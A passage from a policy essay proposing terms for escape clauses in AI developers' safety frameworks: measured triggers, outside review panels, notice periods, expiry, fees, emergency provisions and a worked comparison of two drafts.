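Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thought that a developer could easily worsen its loss figure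 without weakening the model.

A company using an escape clause is tempted to pick whichever measure makes its rival's model look most dangerous. The test therefore has to be the same every time, and its requests have to be kept secret so that nobody can train a model to refuse only those.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem in deciding which uses of computing power a slowdown should restrict. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. An escape clause written with the same preference would keep the safeguard in place in doubtful cases.

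> *Evidence.* Two outside teams must repeat the test, and both must find that the trigger has occurred. If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the safeguard stays.

This term would prevent a company from acting on a rumour or on a forecast that a rival was about to be careless, which Anthropic's 2024 footnote allowed. The bar of 60 requests allows for chance. A model that would answer half of all such requests has about a 3 percent chance of answering 60 or more out of 100, so a score of 60 is fairly good evidence that the true rate is above half.

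Other triggers would need their own margins. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log everything their chips do, and estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If a trigger depended on how much computing power a rival used, a reading 3 percent over the limit would prove little.

A strict standard may exclude a real danger because nobody can prove it. This is most likely when a rival has not released its model. The company must then keep its safeguards even if its suspicion is correct.

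### An outside decision

> *Decision.* A panel of three outside reviewers decides within 14 days whether a trigger has occurred and which safeguards the company may lower. If the panel does not decide in time, the safeguards stay in place.

The United States once told the Court that its own determination was final even if arbitrary. Bazanth finds that judges of the Court have objected to self-judging clauses for more than sixty years. An outside panel meets their objection, but it requires the company to let outsiders make part of a commercial decision.

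Fourteen days is short compared with existing reviews, but the panel has less to check. Anthropic asks the reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. An executive order of June 2026 lets companies submit models to the US government up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Those reviews cover a company's whole assessment of risk or a whole model, while the panel mainly has to check a test of a product that anyone can buy.

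The company might try to choose a friendly panel. Anthropic already has rules against this for its external reviewers, who must not have relatives, partners or housemates at the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. The rule on dependence is the hardest to satisfy, because an evaluator that offends the developers may lose the access it needs for its work.

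One remedy is to let the company choose one reviewer and its rivals another, and have those two choose the third. If each reviewer has a 20 percent chance of wrongly siding with the company, and they err independently, a majority of the panel will do so about 10 percent of the time. The improvement will be smaller if all three worry about losing access to the same companies. Fixed terms and payment in advance would help, since the company could not dismiss a reviewer mid-case. Rivals may choose someone too strict, because they gain when the panel refuses relief.

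Secret evidence creates a different problem. The panel can test a released model without anyone's secrets, but it might need confidential records to decide whether a set of stolen weights is genuine. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The panel could do the same, with one further limit:

> *Secret evidence.* If the decision depends on evidence the panel cannot publish, the panel says so, and the company may lower its safeguards for at most 30 days.

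Requiring public evidence gives the company a reason to seek evidence it can publish. The requirement is somewhat arbitrary, since secret evidence may also be good, but the public is less likely to catch a mistake in secret evidence.

### Reasons, notice and models under assessment

> *Reasons.* When the company invokes the clause, it publishes the trigger, a summary of its evidence and the safeguards it wants to lower. It sends the full evidence to the panel and to any developer it accuses, and that developer has seven days to reply.

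In Djibouti's case against France, the Court accepted France's refusal but found France at fault for giving no reasons. Published reasons also let others object. The accused developer may know that the tests are wrong, or it may repair its model. But a detailed account of a rival's weak filter would help attackers, so only the panel and the rival receive the full evidence.

> *Notice.* No change takes effect until 30 days after the company publishes its reasons. The same notice applies to any amendment of this clause.

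The second sentence matters at least as much as the first, because strict conditions on an escape clause do little if the company can replace the clause without notice. The United States argued in 1984 that it could ignore its notice period because it was only modifying its declaration. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the date the new version takes effect, so it may give no advance notice.

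Thirty days is a compromise. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 19 percent in one month (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19) but nearly triples in six. A company might well refuse to include a clause that imposed a six-month delay.

> *Models under assessment.* If a model's assessment had begun when the company gave notice, no use or amendment of this clause applies to that model or to any version derived from it. An assessment begins no later than the end of training. A later renewal may cover the model.

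The Court continues with a case even if the defendant withdraws its declaration after being sued. This term applies the same idea to a model. It would have prevented Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before releasing the first model to which the standard applied. Without the sentence on when an assessment begins, a company could postpone the formal start.

Companies would probably dislike this term most, because even when a rival really has been careless, they must still hold their newest and most valuable model to the old standard for several months. A more lenient version could let the panel make an exception for a rival's surprise release, but companies would then ask for one every time.

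### Limits on the relief

> *Scope.* The company may lower only a safeguard that the trigger has made useless, and only for the subject concerned. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

If a rival's model gives dangerous answers about chemistry, a developer still has reason to check users who ask about biology and to guard its model weights against thieves. The WTO panel in the Saudi piracy case applied a similar test. The last sentence of the term comes from OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

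The panel will sometimes find usefulness hard to judge. A filter that stops only careless amateurs still has some value if the rival's model is expensive or difficult to find. The company would struggle to call the filter "useless" in such cases, so it might reasonably ask for a looser word, such as "ineffective".

> *Expiry.* The relief ends after 90 days, or seven days after the trigger no longer applies, whichever is earlier. The company may apply for renewal with new evidence.

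Canada called its 1994 fishing reservation temporary, but it was still in force 25 years later. If an exception expires automatically, a company that wants to keep it has to justify renewing it. The company would have to repeat its tests every three months, and customers who relied on the looser rules might lose them at short notice.

> *Cost.* For every 30 days of relief, the company pays a fee, which it has fixed in advance, into a fund for outside safety testing.

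As in Rosendorff and Milner's model, the fee for invoking the escape clause should be high enough to discourage routine use but low enough that a company would pay it in an emergency. But only the company knows what lowering a safeguard is worth to it in ordinary times or in an emergency, and it has a reason to understate both amounts.

In trade, a country that uses a safeguard compensates the exporters it harms. The equivalent here would be for the company that invokes the clause to pay its rivals, but regular payments between competitors over limits on each other's conduct would look very much like a cartel. Paying into a testing fund avoids this problem and benefits the public, which bears the risk.

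> *Response.* If one party uses the clause, another party may pay the same fee to lower the same safeguard for the same subject and period, but remains bound in every other respect. A party that thinks the use was improper may ask the panel to reconsider, but may not release itself from the commitment.

The naval treaty of 1930 is the model for this term. In the earlier example of three companies, A's exit either left B and C bound or released everyone from everything. With a proportionate response, B and C can protect themselves against A without abandoning the rest of the agreement. Everyone pays the fee because otherwise each company would wait for another to invoke the clause first, then follow without paying.

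The term weakens deterrence, because A may hesitate to exit if that would end the whole agreement, but would find it easier to accept losing one safeguard among many. The term also allows a safeguard to disappear across the industry after one company's carelessness. That is tolerable if the safeguard was useless, so it is important that the panel gets the first decision right.

### Emergencies and government orders

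Some emergencies cannot wait 30 days. Suppose attackers are using a rival's model to break into hospitals, and the company's own model could help the hospitals' staff study the attack, except that its filters block questions about malicious code. The company has made a similar promise about cyberattacks. A provisional power would cover this case:

> *Provisional use.* The company may lower a safeguard at once, for identified users only, if delay would probably cause serious harm to people outside the company. Lost sales do not justify provisional use. The panel reviews the decision within 72 hours. If the panel disagrees, the company restores the safeguard within 24 hours and pays twice the normal fee. The company may not publish model weights or take any other step that it cannot reverse.

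The company could lift the filter for the hospitals that afternoon and defend its decision three days later. The basic idea comes from the Agreement on Safeguards, but the proposal limits provisional use to users the company has identified, because an answer that a model has given to a terrorist can't be taken back the way a tariff can be refunded. The power will always be open to some abuse, since a dishonest company would still get up to four days of relief before it had to restore the safeguard.

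A government order that requires more caution than a company promised does not conflict with the company's commitment, so the company can obey it without an escape clause. For example, in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, as Fortune (2026) reports, and then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available.

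A conflict arises only if a government orders the company to remove a safeguard, perhaps for a military customer. The written order then triggers the clause, and the company may lower the safeguard only for the customer and the use that the order covers. The panel still checks that the order exists, but if the deadline is short, the company obeys immediately and the panel checks afterwards, as in an emergency.

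An informal government request should not count, because a company could cite a private conversation with an official that nobody else could check. In August 2026 the White House declined to publish a model-evaluation framework that it had reviewed with several AI companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", Fortune reports. If a formal order is secret, a panel member with security clearance could read it, and the panel could publish only the fact that the government had issued one. A company with friends in government might still ask for the order it wants.

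### One case under two drafts

Suppose companies A and C have both promised the safeguards described above, but their rival R has not. A sells one model with all its safeguards and has another under assessment, whose filters will not be ready until day 100. On day 0, R releases a powerful model with weak filters, and A wants to lower its own safeguards.

The self-judging draft reads, "We may adjust our safeguards if, in our judgment, another frontier developer has released a high-risk system without comparable ones." This is much looser than OpenAI's actual clause, which has four conditions. C has a similar clause.

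| Day | Self-judging draft | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R releases its model. | R releases its model. |
| 2 | A's staff get alarming answers to a few questions. Its leaders decide that R has been careless. | A runs the agreed tests and asks two outside teams to repeat them. |
| 3 | A drops its identity checks and launches its new model without filters. | A keeps its safeguards. |
| 5 | C decides that A and R have both been careless, and drops its own identity checks. | All the teams find that R's model answers more than 60 requests in each subject. A publishes its reasons and sends the evidence to the panel and R. |
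| 10 | R repairs its filter for biology. A and C change nothing. | R repairs its filter for biology and tells the panel. |
| 19 | Nobody has reviewed A's decision. | The panel repeats the tests. R's model still answers 81 chemistry requests, but only 8 about biology. The panel lets A drop identity checks for chemistry on its current model. |
| 35 | A's new model has been on sale for 32 days. | A drops those checks and starts paying the fee. C may do the same. |
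| 100 | A's filters are ready, but nothing obliges A to use them. | A launches its new model with filters. |
| 125 | A and C still have lower safeguards. | The relief expires. If R's chemistry filter is still weak, A may already have applied for a renewal. |

The drafts differ most after day 10. Under the self-judging draft, R has repaired its biology filter, but A has lowered its safeguards in response to R's carelessness, and A's new model answers the same questions without any filter. Under the model clause, none of the three companies offers unrestricted help with biological weapons after day 10.

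The model clause does less good in chemistry. Attackers can use R's model from the first day, so A's identity checks prevent very little, yet A has to keep them for 35 days. A also launches its new model 97 days later than under the self-judging draft. If the model would earn $2 million a day, the delay costs A $194 million in sales, not counting any customers it permanently loses to R.

Whether the delay is worth it depends partly on how capable A's new model is compared with R's. If A's is more capable, its filters still prevent harm that R's model could not cause. If the two were about equal and R had never repaired anything, A would have lost a lot of money for a small gain in safety.

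### What a company could adopt alone

A company could write most of these terms into its own policy now. For each term, the table shows the closest existing model, what the proposal adds, and whether a company can adopt it alone.

| Term | Closest existing model | New in the proposal | Can a company adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Listed circumstances in the GATT security exception | A measured test of a rival's model | Yes |
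| Evidence | Investigation under the Agreement on Safeguards | Repetition by two outside teams | Yes |
| Decision | WTO panels | A 14-day limit | Yes, by contract; a panel that rivals help choose needs rivals |
| Secret evidence | METR's disclosure rights at Anthropic | Shorter relief | Yes |
| Reasons | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The rival's right of reply | Yes |
| Notice | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | The same notice for amendments | Yes |
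| Models under assessment | The Court's rule on pending cases | Application to AI models | Yes |
| Scope | Agreement on Safeguards; OpenAI's adjustment clause | Limits by safeguard and subject | Yes |
| Expiry | Agreement on Safeguards | An early end if the rival improves | Yes |
| Cost | Trade compensation | Payment to a testing fund | Yes |
| Response | London Naval Treaty of 1930 | Limits on how long the response may last | No, needs rivals |
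| Provisional use | Provisional tariffs | Identified users and reversible steps only | Yes |

A company that adopts a clause alone can also repeal it alone, though it would have to wait out its own notice period. California's SB 53 might help enforce that wait. If a company put the notice period for amendments in the framework it publishes under that law and then changed the clause overnight, it would arguably be violating the framework, and the attorney general could sue. Companies may not welcome this legal risk, but accepting it could make their promises more credible to rivals.

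Developers have had good occasions to add such terms. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working on its new framework and wanted to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. They agreed to external audits, board-level scrutiny and other oversight, and the White House was considering making the accord binding, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports. A company that already admits auditors could ask them to review its escape clause too. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could probably do much of the panel's work.

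The terms that depend on rivals' participation raise competition law problems. The model clause is somewhat safer than the common auditor that Felstead discusses, because a decision about A never forces C to stop anything and only permits C to do what A may do. But the promises themselves may still restrict output. Companies could reduce the risk by hiring the reviewers under separate contracts and leaving prices and launch dates out of their notices.

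Only a statute can bind a company like R, which has promised nothing, or give outsiders a right to inspect its unreleased models. A statute would also largely remove the competition problem. The companies say they want some kind of legislation. Amodei proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI and a slower pace at the frontier. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI favours combining collective action by developers with government intervention, and promises concrete proposals on pacing soon. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, offers a starting point for shared safety standards. A legislature that adopted such standards could attach an escape clause to them, but it would probably be slow to replace an obsolete test.

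Some companies would refuse a clause this strict, especially if they had to accept it first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way around a similar reluctance among individual researchers. Each would promise to stop advancing AI for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues at every frontier laboratory made the same promise. A website would publish the number of signatories but keep their names confidential until the condition was met.

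Companies could agree to adopt the clause only if enough others do. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing. If all five must agree, the clause has a 33 percent chance of taking effect (0.8⁵). If four are enough, the chance rises to 74 percent. A fifth company that stayed out could then take advantage of the others, although the triggers would give them some relief if it released a dangerous model. Linked promises also look more like an agreement under competition law than separate policies do, so the companies would need legal advice first.

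The promise could also be narrower. States have been more willing to accept jurisdiction that is hard to leave when it is narrow than when it is broad, and a company might accept the full clause for one safeguard in one subject. If it still refused to let outsiders decide, it could begin with a panel that only publishes its opinion. In the example, such a panel could not have stopped A from dropping its biology checks on day 35, but by then the panel's explanation of why they were still needed would have been public for 16 days.
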